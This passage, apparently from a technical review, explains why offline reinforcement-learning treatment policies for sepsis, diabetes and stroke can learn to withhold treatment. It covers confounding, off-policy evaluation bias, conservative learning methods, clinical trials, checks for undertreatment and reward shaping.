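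Patients cannot be grouped by information that the database does not contain. Ji and colleagues examined a man whose heart and lungs were failing because of a large lung tumour. The agent they studied recommended restrained use of fluids and vasopressors, and its model predicted that he would survive for at least 90 days in all five simulated courses. He died soon after the recorded period. The state did not include his cancer, so the model could not take into account the main reason he was likely to die.

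One response is to allow for hidden confounding without trying to identify it. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bounds how good or bad a policy could be, assuming the hidden factor has a given strength. To test the method, the researchers removed many untreated patients with high blood pressure and many aspirin-treated patients with low blood pressure, then deleted the blood-pressure variable. The method found the best policy across most assumed strengths, but did worse when the assumed strength was very small. In a real hospital database nobody knows the correct strength, so clinicians would have to judge what is plausible.

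### When no severe patient went untreated

If doctors treated every severe patient, even a perfect record of severity cannot show what happens to severe patients without treatment. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

The algorithm must still assign a value to the null action, and how it does so depends on its design. Suppose it keeps a table in which every value starts at 0, and the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. If 40% of treated patients die, treatment has a value of +20 and the agent treats. If 60% die, treatment has a value of −20, so the agent chooses the untried null action, which is still at 0. Such an agent would abandon the usual treatment only where more than half of the patients died. This fits the pattern Gottesman and colleagues found, although they do not explain how their algorithm valued untried actions.

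In such a table, an untried overdose would also be worth 0, so the starting value alone does not favour inaction over other untried choices. Neural networks may be more biased towards inaction because they extrapolate from similar patients. The untreated patients most similar to the severe ones are usually less ill, and many survive, so the network can wrongly predict that severe patients would also do well without treatment.

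Liu and colleagues' system marks these actions as "unobserved" rather than giving them a value, and shows clinicians a range of acceptable doses instead of a single recommendation. To measure uncertainty, they also retrained the agent on 100 resampled versions of the data, but they point out that resampling cannot detect bias. In the example with one shared state, nearly every resampled dataset would again make treatment look harmful.

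### Small samples favour whatever is rare

An action that clinicians took only a few times can also look better than it is. In a Q-learning update, the value of the next state is the highest estimate for any action available there. If some estimates are too high by chance, the highest is likely to be one of them, and the error passes back to the estimated values of earlier decisions.

Ji and colleagues reproduced the AI Clinician, a sepsis agent that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, and found a state in which it recommended a treatment that only six patients had received. Clinicians had most often given patients in this state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. The agent recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, which all six patients who received it had survived. This is hardly evidence that the larger dose is better,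 because six out of six patients would survive about 60% of the time if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate.

Here the error led to overtreatment. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely taken the agent's preferred action. In 99 of them clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, while the agent recommended vasopressors in 87. Small samples lead the agent to favour actions that are unusual for the patient's condition. For stable patients that often means a large dose, and for the sickest patients it can mean no treatment.

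Programmers can also make no treatment the default. The AI Clinician's code discards any action that clinicians took fewer than five times in a state. If this leaves no actions, the policy defaults to no treatment, even though the agent has learned nothing about that state.

### Treatments missing from the record

Hospital databases sometimes omit treatments that patients received. Liu and colleagues warn that a missing entry makes the dose a clinician gave look lower than it was. The algorithm then attributes the outcome to less treatment than the patient received.

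In the invented example, suppose the state records severity correctly but 20% of treatments are missing at random. Among the severe patients, 72 are correctly recorded as treated, and 40% of them die. The patients recorded as untreated include the 10 who were truly untreated and 18 who were treated. Their combined mortality is 47%, compared with 60% for the truly untreated patients alone, so the apparent benefit of treatment falls from 20 percentage points to 7.

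Random omissions alone cannot make an effective treatment look harmful, because they only mix some treated patients into the untreated group. But they shrink the treatment's apparent benefit, so a smaller bias from another source can reverse the comparison. When all 200 patients share one state, the same omissions instead make the null action look slightly worse, because they move some of the sicker patients into the untreated group and raise its mortality from 15% to about 19%.

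Omissions may not be random either. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, note that errors can depend on how ill the patient is, and can arise from delayed charting or a difference between the drug ordered and the drug given. Their evaluation method uses the patient's next state as a clue to the true treatment. For example, a sudden rise in blood pressure could suggest that the patient received a vasopressor. The method assumes that, once the patient's state and true treatment are known, recording errors are unrelated to what happens next.

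### Methods that stay close to clinicians

Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers consider only actions with enough data to evaluate and prefer policies similar to physicians'. They argue that records cannot reveal an excellent treatment that nobody tried, but can help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". Several offline methods build this restriction into training.

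Batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, first estimates how often clinicians take each action in a state. For a fixed list of doses, it then allows action a only if

π_b(a|s) ≥ τ × max π_b(a′|s)

where π_b is the clinicians' estimated policy, the maximum is over every action a′ on the list, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.5, an action must be at least half as common as the most common one. Where clinicians almost always treat the sickest patients, this rule excludes the null action and would prevent the error Gottesman and colleagues found. But if clinicians gave no drug to 70% of the patients in a state and a full dose to the other 30%, it would exclude the full dose, however good the outcomes were.

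Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, does not exclude any action. It lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records by adding a penalty to the usual training error:

α × (average Q under μ − average Q under π_b)

Here μ is a comparison policy and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single state and a fixed μ, minimising the total gives

Q(s, a) = ordinary estimate − α × [μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]

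Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises a treatment for being rare in the records, even if it is effective. Suppose clinicians gave a low dose 90% of the time and a high dose 10% of the time. If μ, the distribution over actions whose values CQL pushes down, gives each dose equal weight, and α, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, CQL raises the low dose's value by 0.04 and lowers the high dose's by 0.40. If survival is worth +1 and death −1, the high dose would have to save 22 more patients in every 100 before the agent preferred it. In practice, μ usually gives more weight to actions with high estimated values, so the size of the penalty will differ.

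Neither BCQ nor CQL removes confounding. In the example with one shared state, doctors treated half of the patients, so both actions are equally common. BCQ would allow both actions, CQL would not penalise the null action for being rare, and both methods would still recommend no treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same general point, that researchers using such methods must still ask why clinicians chose each action and which relevant variables are missing.

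Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows that confounding can produce a false improvement despite conservative training. The study used data on 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. A policy trained with CQL, a conservative method, to choose drugs that prevent blood clots appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002). The reward was based largely on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was at the start. After Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that patients' initial condition could predict, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). Confounding did not produce a do-nothing policy in this case.

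The same subtraction would help in the invented example, provided severity is recorded. Average mortality is 42% for severe patients and 9.5% for mild ones. Given these averages, the treated group has 2.25 fewer deaths than expected and the untreated group has 2.25 more, so treatment correctly looks better. But the apparent benefit is only 4.5 percentage points, while the true average benefit is 12.5. Rhee uses the method as a stress test, not as an estimate of how well a treatment works.

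### Nambiar and colleagues' sampling remedy

Conservative methods can cause undertreatment when low doses dominate the records. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues studied this in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023). In their 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, the most common of the 25 actions was the lowest dose range of both fluids and vasopressors. It made up 27.1% of the four-hour decision steps, while the least common action made up 1.9%.

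Nambiar and colleagues used data from 1,302,461 clinic visits by people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. Doctors most often left treatment unchanged, doing so at 64.0% of all visits and at 51.2% of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was above the 7% target. They suggest that this may reflect clinical inertia, a failure to intensify treatment because of limited time or expertise.

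Their remedy is to change how often each action appears in the training data. They tried three versions, all of which draw records at random with replacement:

- Undersampling reduces the number of records for common actions.
- Oversampling repeats records of rare actions.
- Combined sampling gives every action the same number of records.

Sampling changes π_b in the CQL formula. If the two doses in the earlier example each made up half of the training data, the adjustment would be zero for both. Sampling therefore makes the agent less reluctant to choose rare treatments, but it leaves confounding in place because it does not change the recorded outcomes of each action in a given state. In the shared-state example, recorded mortality would still be 36.5% with treatment and 15% without.

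Nambiar and colleagues repeated training on three random splits of the patients. The sepsis value below is an off-policy estimate, calculated by reweighting past patients to match the new policy. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the three splits. The final column gives the number of visits with HbA1c above 7% at which the policy increased a dose or added a drug.

| Policy | Sepsis: agreement with clinicians | Sepsis: estimated value | Diabetes: treatment intensified |
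|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 0.095 ± 0.038 | 40.3% |
| CQL, α = 1.0 | 30.1% | 0.175 ± 0.018 | 37.8% |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 31.3% | 0.203 ± 0.075 | 57.5% |
| CQL with undersampling | 28.0% | 0.191 ± 0.053 | 73.5% |
| CQL with oversampling | 28.5% | 0.180 ± 0.044 | 40.8% |
| CQL with combined sampling | 25.3% | 0.210 ± 0.035 | 76.1% |

In sepsis, sampling led the agent to recommend the highest doses of both treatments more often. The evidence that this would help patients is weak. Combined sampling raised the estimated value from 0.175 to 0.210, but lowering α alone raised it to 0.203, and the spreads overlap. All of these estimates come from past records, and none were tested on new patients.

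The result is clearer for diabetes, where standard CQL intensified treatment slightly less often than doctors did, so it had largely learned their reluctance to change treatment. Combined sampling doubled the rate of intensification, but a higher rate is not always better, because some patients above the target may have good reasons to stay on their current treatment. Double deep Q-learning, an older algorithm without the conservative penalty, intensified treatment at 97.5% of visits by patients above the target but agreed with doctors at only 1.5% of all visits.

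More active treatment also brought more breaches of safety guidelines. One rule was not to start a sulphonylurea, a type of diabetes drug, in patients over 70. Compliance fell from 98.7% with standard CQL to 93.1% with combined sampling. Removing forbidden drugs from the agent's choices enforced such rules but lowered the intensification rate from 76.1% to 68.5%, still well above the doctors' rate.

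More recently, *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) used two generative models to create artificial patient histories for treatments that are rare in the records, such as vasopressors. This can balance the data, but a generative model trained on confounded records is likely to reproduce the same link between treatment and death in its artificial patients.

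### When staying close means copying inaction

Keeping a policy close to clinicians' choices prevents inaction only where clinicians usually treat, and can make undertreatment worse where they usually do not. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds policies from the treatments clinicians chose most often in each state, optionally using recorded outcomes as well. If clinicians gave a needed drug to only 45% of similar patients, a policy that always copied the most common choice would withhold it from all of them.

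Agents that agree with clinicians at similar rates can also differ widely in the treatments they recommend. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023) trained a standard BCQ agent on data from 19,287 sepsis patients. The agent almost never recommended more than 500 ml of fluid in four hours, although clinicians gave that much to some critically ill patients. The researchers suspect that too few patients received these large volumes, and that those patients differed too much from one another, for the agent to learn the effect.

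Their solution was to estimate the two treatments separately and add the results:

Q(s, fluid, vasopressor) = q₁(s, fluid) + q₂(s, vasopressor)

The agent can then learn about a large fluid volume from every patient who received it, whatever their vasopressor dose. The new agent recommended volumes above 500 ml more often than the old one. Both agents agreed with clinicians on about 62.4% of decisions, so overall agreement would not have revealed that the old agent had nearly stopped recommending large volumes. The method can give misleading results if the drugs interact strongly, for example if each raises blood pressure alone but the combination lowers it.

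Dividing doses into more levels brings back the shortage of data, because there are fewer records of each combination of doses. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) increased the number of dose levels in the sepsis task from 5 to 14 for each treatment, giving 196 combinations. Its method of combining separate estimates outperformed Tang and colleagues' version across the action spaces tested, in a comparison that also used past records.

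Language models can have the same limit. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several treatments, and a separate model picks among them mainly by estimated long-term value. The number of proposals controls how far the system can move from clinicians' habits. If the language model gives a needed dose a 2% probability, that dose will appear in only about 15% of random sets of eight proposals. Adding proposals makes the dose more likely to appear, but also gives the second model more chances to pick a treatment whose value it has overestimated. Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy does better than clinicians on held-out MIMIC-III patients, but they caution that imitating clinicians does not guarantee enough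 data for every treatment the system selects.

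## How can a do-nothing policy be told from justified restraint?

The most direct way to tell a do-nothing policy from a careful one is to look at what it does in states where patients need treatment, because counting null actions cannot separate the two. Researchers more often use past records to estimate how patients would fare under the policy, but these estimates can be badly wrong. On one set of sepsis records, never treating anyone appeared to produce better outcomes than the clinicians' decisions.

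### How importance sampling reuses past patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under another policy, in this case the clinicians'. Many methods rely on importance sampling, which weights each past patient by how well the recorded decisions match the new policy. For patient n, the weight is

wₙ = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π_e is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, π_b is the clinicians' probability, and ∏ₜ multiplies the ratios for all decision steps. If clinicians had a 50% chance of giving the recorded treatment and the new policy would always give it, the ratio for that step is 2. If the new policy would never give it, the ratio is 0 and the patient drops out, however well the other decisions match.

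The basic estimate multiplies each patient's return Rₙ by the weight and averages over all N patients. Given enough data it is correct, but it can swing wildly. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, where returns could only lie between −100 and 100, estimates of this kind were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ

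This keeps the estimate within a realistic range but adds some bias. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ², which equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal and falls as the weight becomes concentrated on a few patients.

The earlier invented example, in which doctors treated 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones, shows when the method works. If nobody had received treatment, 35% would have died. The table gives the weighted estimate for a never-treat policy in three situations:

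| What the records contain | Weight of each untreated severe patient | Weight of each untreated mild patient | Estimated mortality | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, with 10 severe patients untreated | 10 | 1.11 | 35% | 36 |
| No information on severity | 2 | 2 | 15% | 100 |
| Severity, but doctors treated every severe patient | No such patients | 1.11 | 10% | 90 |

In the first row, the ten untreated severe patients represent all 100, and the estimate is right. In the second, confounding by severity makes a policy of never treating look safe. In the third, the records describe severity perfectly, but no untreated patients can represent the severe ones, so the estimate covers only the mild ones. The correct estimate has the smallest effective sample size of the three.

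### Why never treating can look best

A hospital stay involves many decisions, which makes the third situation almost unavoidable. A never-treat policy gives the null action a probability of 1 at every step, so a single dose at any step reduces a patient's weight to zero. Only patients who were never treated keep a nonzero weight.

Suppose clinicians withhold treatment at 80% of steps for stable patients and at 20% of steps for very ill ones. After three steps, 51% of the stable patients and 0.8% of the very ill ones are still untreated. After 13 steps, the figures are 5.5% and less than one in a billion. The weights would correct for this in principle by counting a very ill patient who went untreated for 13 steps about 1.2 billion times, but in practice the data contain no such patient. The remaining patients were mostly less ill and had short stays, and the estimate counts their survival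 as a result of withholding treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues found this bias when they compared four policies on 50 random splits of the data: the learned policy, the clinicians' own, one that chose treatments at random and one that never treated. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, a variant in which later decisions do not affect the weight of earlier rewards, never treating appeared to outperform the other three. The estimates were noisy, and the order changed under the weighted doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a model of the rewards. The learned policy then appeared best, and the estimates for never treating and for random treatment had very wide ranges.

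The evidence for the learned policy was also limited. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero, and they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. The evidence was only slightly better for a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice, with 167 patients and an average stay of six intervals. These patient counts include everyone with a weight above zero, so the formula above would give the same number or a lower one.

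Short stays can raise a policy's estimated value even if the patients are no healthier. Gottesman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per interval and a final reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. At 21% mortality, the value is about 30 for a stay of 13 intervals and about 48 for a stay of 3.7 intervals, only because the reward arrives sooner.

A policy can benefit from the same bias by leaving only the sickest patients untreated. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, warn that a sepsis policy that never treated critical patients would get a misleadingly high score. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so their weights tend towards zero and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate. The team chose not to use statistical off-policy evaluation.

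Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, because more patients then keep a weight above zero. Pei and colleagues' language-model policy has this form, with an exact formula for the probability of each treatment. But if a do-nothing policy is softened in this way for the evaluation, the estimate describes a different policy. A policy that chose the null action with 90% probability at each step would leave only about 25% of patients untreated throughout 13 steps, so a good result for it is little evidence about a policy that never treats.

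### Why plots of mortality against dose are misleading

Instead of using importance sampling, some researchers plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, patients seem to do best when clinicians agree with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

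The never-treat policy always recommends a dose of zero, so the difference between the recommended and actual dose equals the actual dose. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference.

The other two policies produce similar curves because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Each drug had a zero level and four higher levels, each containing a quarter of the nonzero doses. Most doses were small and a few were enormous, so the typical doses in every level but the top one were close to zero on the plot's scale. Recommending any of the lower four levels therefore looks almost the same on the plot as recommending nothing, and a random policy picks one of those levels 80% of the time. Levels of equal width would reduce this problem but leave very few observations for the most severely ill patients. Gottesman and colleagues advise against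 using this kind of plot.

### Testing the evaluation with obviously bad policies

An evaluation method that gives a plainly bad policy a high score can't be relied on to judge a policy with subtler faults. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem using sepsis records from MIMIC-III in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate treatment policies. They compared ten policies, including ones that gave no drugs, gave the maximum dose or chose at random, across nine measures, 13 patient groups and three rewards. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

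The results below use a reward based on NEWS2, a score that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. Returns closer to zero are better, and the clinicians' average return was −4.39. The dose error is the typical difference between the policy's fluid dose and the dose clinicians gave.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate | Fluid dose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 646 |
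| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 | 862 |
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 | 671 |
| Baseline labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 | 646 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 | 639 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 542 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 | 626 |

Weighted importance sampling scored the no-drug policy slightly below the clinicians, as one would hope, but scored random treatment well above them. The doubly robust method scored every policy in the table far above the clinicians, with the deep Q-network first and the maximum dose second. Whether never treating scores highest therefore depends on the estimator, the reward and the patients, so a researcher has to run the comparison each time.

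The last row, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), is also suspicious. It had the same weighted score as the no-drug policy, both overall and in a subgroup of patients who recovered quickly, as well as almost the same doubly robust score and a similar dose error. BCQ excludes treatments that are rare in the records, so it could plausibly have learned to give no drugs to many patients. Similar scores do not prove similar doses, and Luo and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but a count of BCQ's null actions would settle the question.

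Part of the instability arises because researchers have to estimate π_b, the clinicians' treatment probabilities. Patients whose treatment was unusual get the largest weights, and Luo and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities were often least accurate for these patients. If the true probability of a treatment is 2% and the estimate is 1%, the weight doubles. The same error at three steps multiplies the weight by eight. Calibration, a standard correction for overconfident probabilities, made the largest weights even larger in Luo and colleagues' data.

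### Do newer evaluation methods solve the problem?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids importance weights. It repeatedly fits action values for one fixed policy, using

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π_e(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π_e(s′) is the action the new policy would take there. Every recorded step contributes, including those where clinicians chose differently from the policy.

Rhee's 2026 stroke study shows why researchers might prefer FQE. Importance sampling left an effective sample size of about 94 of the 44,894 patients (0.21%). Across about 450 training runs, the values the agents learned for their own policies were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. But FQE alone did not prevent a false positive, since it produced the apparent gain of 0.0101 described in the previous section.

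That gain had passed a test for hidden confounding. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, on a scale where 1 means no link. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37, which would normally be reassuring. The test could not detect the actual problem, which was that stroke severity, a recorded factor, affected the result through the reward. When Rhee removed the predictable effect of severity from only the final reward, the estimated gain became a loss of 0.0065. In a separate analysis of disability after one year, a gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. The original gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that researchers consider clinically important.

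After testing 14 reward designs, Rhee proposes a six-step checklist:

1. Confirm the result with FQE.
2. Require an effective sample size of at least 10% before relying on importance sampling.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Remove baseline severity from the reward.
5. Compare the result with other causal methods.
6. Check whether it holds across subgroups.

Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy would fail the checklist's second step, with 25 patients instead of the required 386. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere. It also lacks a comparison with a policy that never treats. This matters because FQE, like training, has to extrapolate when the records contain no untreated severe patients, so it can also overestimate the value of not treating.

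Errors in the treatment records can also hide the harm of never treating. Bian and colleagues compared always giving intravenous treatment with never giving it, using MIMIC-III sepsis data and an outcome based on SOFA, an organ-failure score where lower is better. An estimator that assumed the recorded treatments were correct gave nearly equal scores, 66.29 for always treating and 67.15 for never treating. Their own estimator, which allows for recording errors, gave 62.10 and 68.63, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Under this estimator, always treating also scored better than treating only patients with a SOFA score of at least 3, which scored 65.92. The true values are unknown, so this does not establish that every patient should be treated, but a near-tie with a never-treat policy should prompt a closer look at the data.

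### Does treatment increase with need?

Researchers can also examine a policy's decisions without estimating outcomes. Suppose two policies each make 1,000 decisions, 900 for stable patients and 100 for patients in shock. The first treats every patient in shock and no stable patients. The second withholds treatment 90% of the time in both groups. Both choose the null action 900 times, but the second leaves 90 patients in shock untreated. If the stable patients need no treatment, the first policy shows justified restraint and the second is close to a do-nothing policy.

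Nanayakkara and colleagues used this kind of check on their sepsis agents, which chose among nine combinations of fluids and vasopressors every hour. The agents recommended vasopressors more often as blood pressure fell, and did so consistently for patients close to death. The result held when the team changed the learning algorithm and how they sampled the training data. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* similarly reports that all three of its methods recommended more vasopressor at lower blood pressure. The methods' value estimates had overlapping confidence intervals, so the recommended doses gave clearer evidence against a do-nothing policy than the estimated outcomes did.

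Agreement with clinicians is a poor substitute for this check. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' data, clinicians gave vasopressors in only about 40% of the states that preceded a death, and that share fell quickly in the last ten hours before death. The team notes that families often decide, after talking to the physician, to stop life-prolonging treatment, and that the training data did not include these decisions.

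A policy trained to copy clinicians could therefore learn to withdraw blood-pressure support from patients because they are dying. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this problem "toxic mimicry" and reports that mean squared error, the average squared difference from clinicians' doses, fails to detect it. The error is low because the policy copies the withdrawal. Giving no vasopressor is justified restraint for a patient who has chosen comfort care, but it could be fatal for another patient with the same recorded measurements. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the patient's wishes.

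### What the restrictive-fluid trials support

Randomised trials give better evidence about restraint than hospital records, because patients are assigned to receive less treatment at random, so the groups start out similar. Two large trials tested whether patients with sepsis do better with less intravenous fluid.

*Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff et al., 2022) reports the CLASSIC trial, which enrolled 1,554 patients in European intensive-care units who had already received at least one litre of fluid. In the restrictive group, clinicians could give more fluid for specific reasons, including signs of severely reduced blood flow, such as a lactate level of at least 4 mmol/L. This group received a median of about 1.8 litres in intensive care, compared with 3.8 litres under standard care. Within 90 days, 42.3% of the restrictive group and 42.1% of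 the standard group had died.

The CLOVERS trial, run at 60 US hospitals and published by the PETAL Network in 2023 as *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, enrolled 1,563 patients whose blood pressure had stayed low after one to three litres of fluid. The restrictive group received vasopressors earlier than the liberal group and about 2.1 litres less fluid over the first 24 hours, though clinicians could still give rescue fluid to patients with signs of severe depletion. By day 90, 14.0% of the restrictive group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before going home.

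Neither trial found a significant difference in mortality, although the confidence intervals include a benefit or harm of a few percentage points. A policy that recommends less fluid than clinicians usually give is therefore not necessarily undertreating its patients. But the trials do not support a policy of never treating. Every patient had received fluid before the comparison began, those in the restrictive groups could receive more if they deteriorated, and many received vasopressors. Neither trial had an untreated group, so the trials, like the hospital records, provide no evidence about what happens to severely ill patients who receive neither fluid nor vasopressors.

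The trial protocols can also help test a policy. CLASSIC's list of reasons for giving fluid describes states in which even a restrictive clinician might give it. If a policy regularly recommends zero fluid in those states, it is more restrictive than what the trial tested.

### Six checks for a do-nothing policy

The following checks look for different signs of undertreatment, and a do-nothing policy can pass some of them.

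| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same evaluation on a policy that always gives zero | It scores about as well as the clinicians or the learned policy | The evaluation may rank never treating correctly but overrate other bad policies, as with random treatment in Luo and colleagues' data |
| Plot the recommended dose against a measure of need, such as blood pressure, lactate or glucose | The dose stays flat or falls as the patient gets worse | Doses can rise with need and still be far too small, and the chosen measure may not capture the need |
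| Count the share of severe states in which the policy gives nothing or a negligible dose | The share is high, or much higher than the clinicians' | Doses just above the cut-off count as treatment, and some untreated patients may have chosen comfort care |
| Report the harms of undertreatment and overtreatment separately | One harm almost disappears while the other becomes common | Some harms take years to appear, and with past records the harms under a new policy are themselves estimates |
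| Report the effective sample size, with the severity and length of stay of the patients who count | Few patients remain, or those who remain are healthier and leave sooner | A large effective sample size does not rule out confounding or missing groups of patients |
| Ask clinicians to review individual cases | They cannot explain why a deteriorating patient should go untreated | Reviewers see only a few cases, share some of the habits in the records and may lack the same missing information |

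Researchers should define "severe" and "negligible" with clinicians before they see the policy's results, because a definition chosen to fit those results can make the third check meaningless. They should also add up doses over several hours, because small shortfalls can accumulate, as they did with Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin agent.

The fourth check is easiest in a simulator, where researchers can observe the effects of both errors. For insulin, they can report time below 70 mg/dL and time above 180 mg/dL. Fox and colleagues' agents for adolescent#002 would fail this check. An average across patients could hide such a failure, so researchers should report results for each patient, or at least the worst results.

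Clinician reviewers will learn more from severe cases where the policy withholds treatment, especially those where the treating clinicians gave a large dose, than from a random sample. A random sample would contain mostly stable patients for whom giving nothing is uncontroversial. Reviewers should see the notes as well as the measurements the agent used, since the notes may record a tumour or a decision to stop life support. Hiding the outcome at first would also help, so that reviewers don't approve of withholding treatment simply because the patient survived.

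## Can changing the reward stop the agent from doing nothing?

Changing the reward can stop an agent from doing nothing, but the change has to match the cause. If doing nothing is optimal under the current reward, the designer must change the reward so that a different policy earns the most. If the reward already favours treatment but the agent has still learned to do nothing, extra rewards along the way may help it find the better policy. Some extra rewards create new problems, and one kind has led agents to overdose virtual patients.

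### Why potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy

Reward shaping means adding terms to the reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is normally higher for healthier states. When the patient moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

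F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains points when the patient improves and loses them when the patient deteriorates. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. In a long episode, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero and leaves only −Φ(s₀). For an episode that can end early, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

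The agent can't influence the state it starts from. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount:

Q\*(s, a) with shaping = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

In the earlier invented example, the penalty for a low is H = 90 points, so withholding insulin loses 10 points and dosing loses 11. If high glucose has a potential of −10, shaping adds 10 points to both options. Withholding is now worth 0 and dosing −1, so withholding is still better, and no other choice of Φ would reverse the order. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping term without this form changes the best policy in at least one decision problem.

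### How shaping can speed up learning

Shaping is more useful when the reward favours treatment but the benefit arrives late. In the version of the example with H = 50 and slow insulin, a dose lowers the reward by 2 points immediately and raises it by 5 points 12 steps later, relative to withholding.

Suppose the designer gives a potential of 5γᵏ to any state in which a dose will take effect in k steps, and a potential of zero to other states. With γ = 0.99, the extra rewards are:

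- 4.43 points when the agent gives the dose
- 0 points at each step while the insulin is on its way
- −5 points when the insulin acts, which cancels the real gain

The agent now receives the dose's full net value, 4.43 − 2 = 2.43 points, as soon as it gives the dose. The benefit no longer has to propagate back through 12 updates.

With γ = 0.9, the same method gives the agent only 1.41 points for the dose. This is less than the 2-point penalty, so the agent learns sooner not to treat. When a reward favours a do-nothing policy, good shaping helps the agent reach it faster.

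The potential in this example is ideal because the designer already knew what the dose was worth. In practice the designer has to guess, and a poor guess can slow learning, although it leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent's description of the patient must also include active insulin, or the agent cannot connect the extra points to their cause.

### Shaping and treatments nobody tried

The theorem is about the best policy, which may differ from the policy that an algorithm learns from incomplete data. In the earlier example where clinicians treated every severe patient and 60% died, treatment had an estimated value of −20, while the untried null action kept its starting value of 0 and looked better.

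If the designer gives this severe state a potential of −50, shaping raises the estimate for treatment by 50 points, to +30. The estimate for the null action stays at 0 because the records contain nothing that could update it, so the agent now treats. With a potential of +50, the estimate for treatment would fall to −70, and the agent would withhold treatment by a wider margin than before.

The true best policy is the same in all of these cases. Shaping has only changed the default value of an action that nobody tried, from 0 to effectively Φ(s). A sensible potential can therefore prevent the agent from leaving severely ill patients untreated, but the potential reflects the designer's belief about how ill they are and adds no evidence about what happens to them without treatment.

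### Terms that do change the best policy

If the reward wrongly favours inaction, the designer needs to add a term that does not cancel. One option is to penalise the null action when the patient appears to need treatment. In the example with H = 90, adding 2 points to the penalty for withholding raises it from 10 to 12, so the agent prefers the dose, which has a penalty of 11.

Removing the 2-point penalty for the dose would have the same effect, since the agent would then lose 9 points by dosing and 10 by withholding. Either change is an improvement only if the original reward was wrong. Otherwise, both lead the agent to give doses that do more harm than good.

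A penalty for inaction also has a loophole, because the agent can avoid it by giving a negligible dose, which would still be a do-nothing policy. Penalising the patient's condition, for example by deducting points at every step with high glucose, closes this loophole because only an effective dose reduces the penalty. But an agent that loses points at every step can also stop the losses by ending the episode.

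### When an overdose scores better than high glucose

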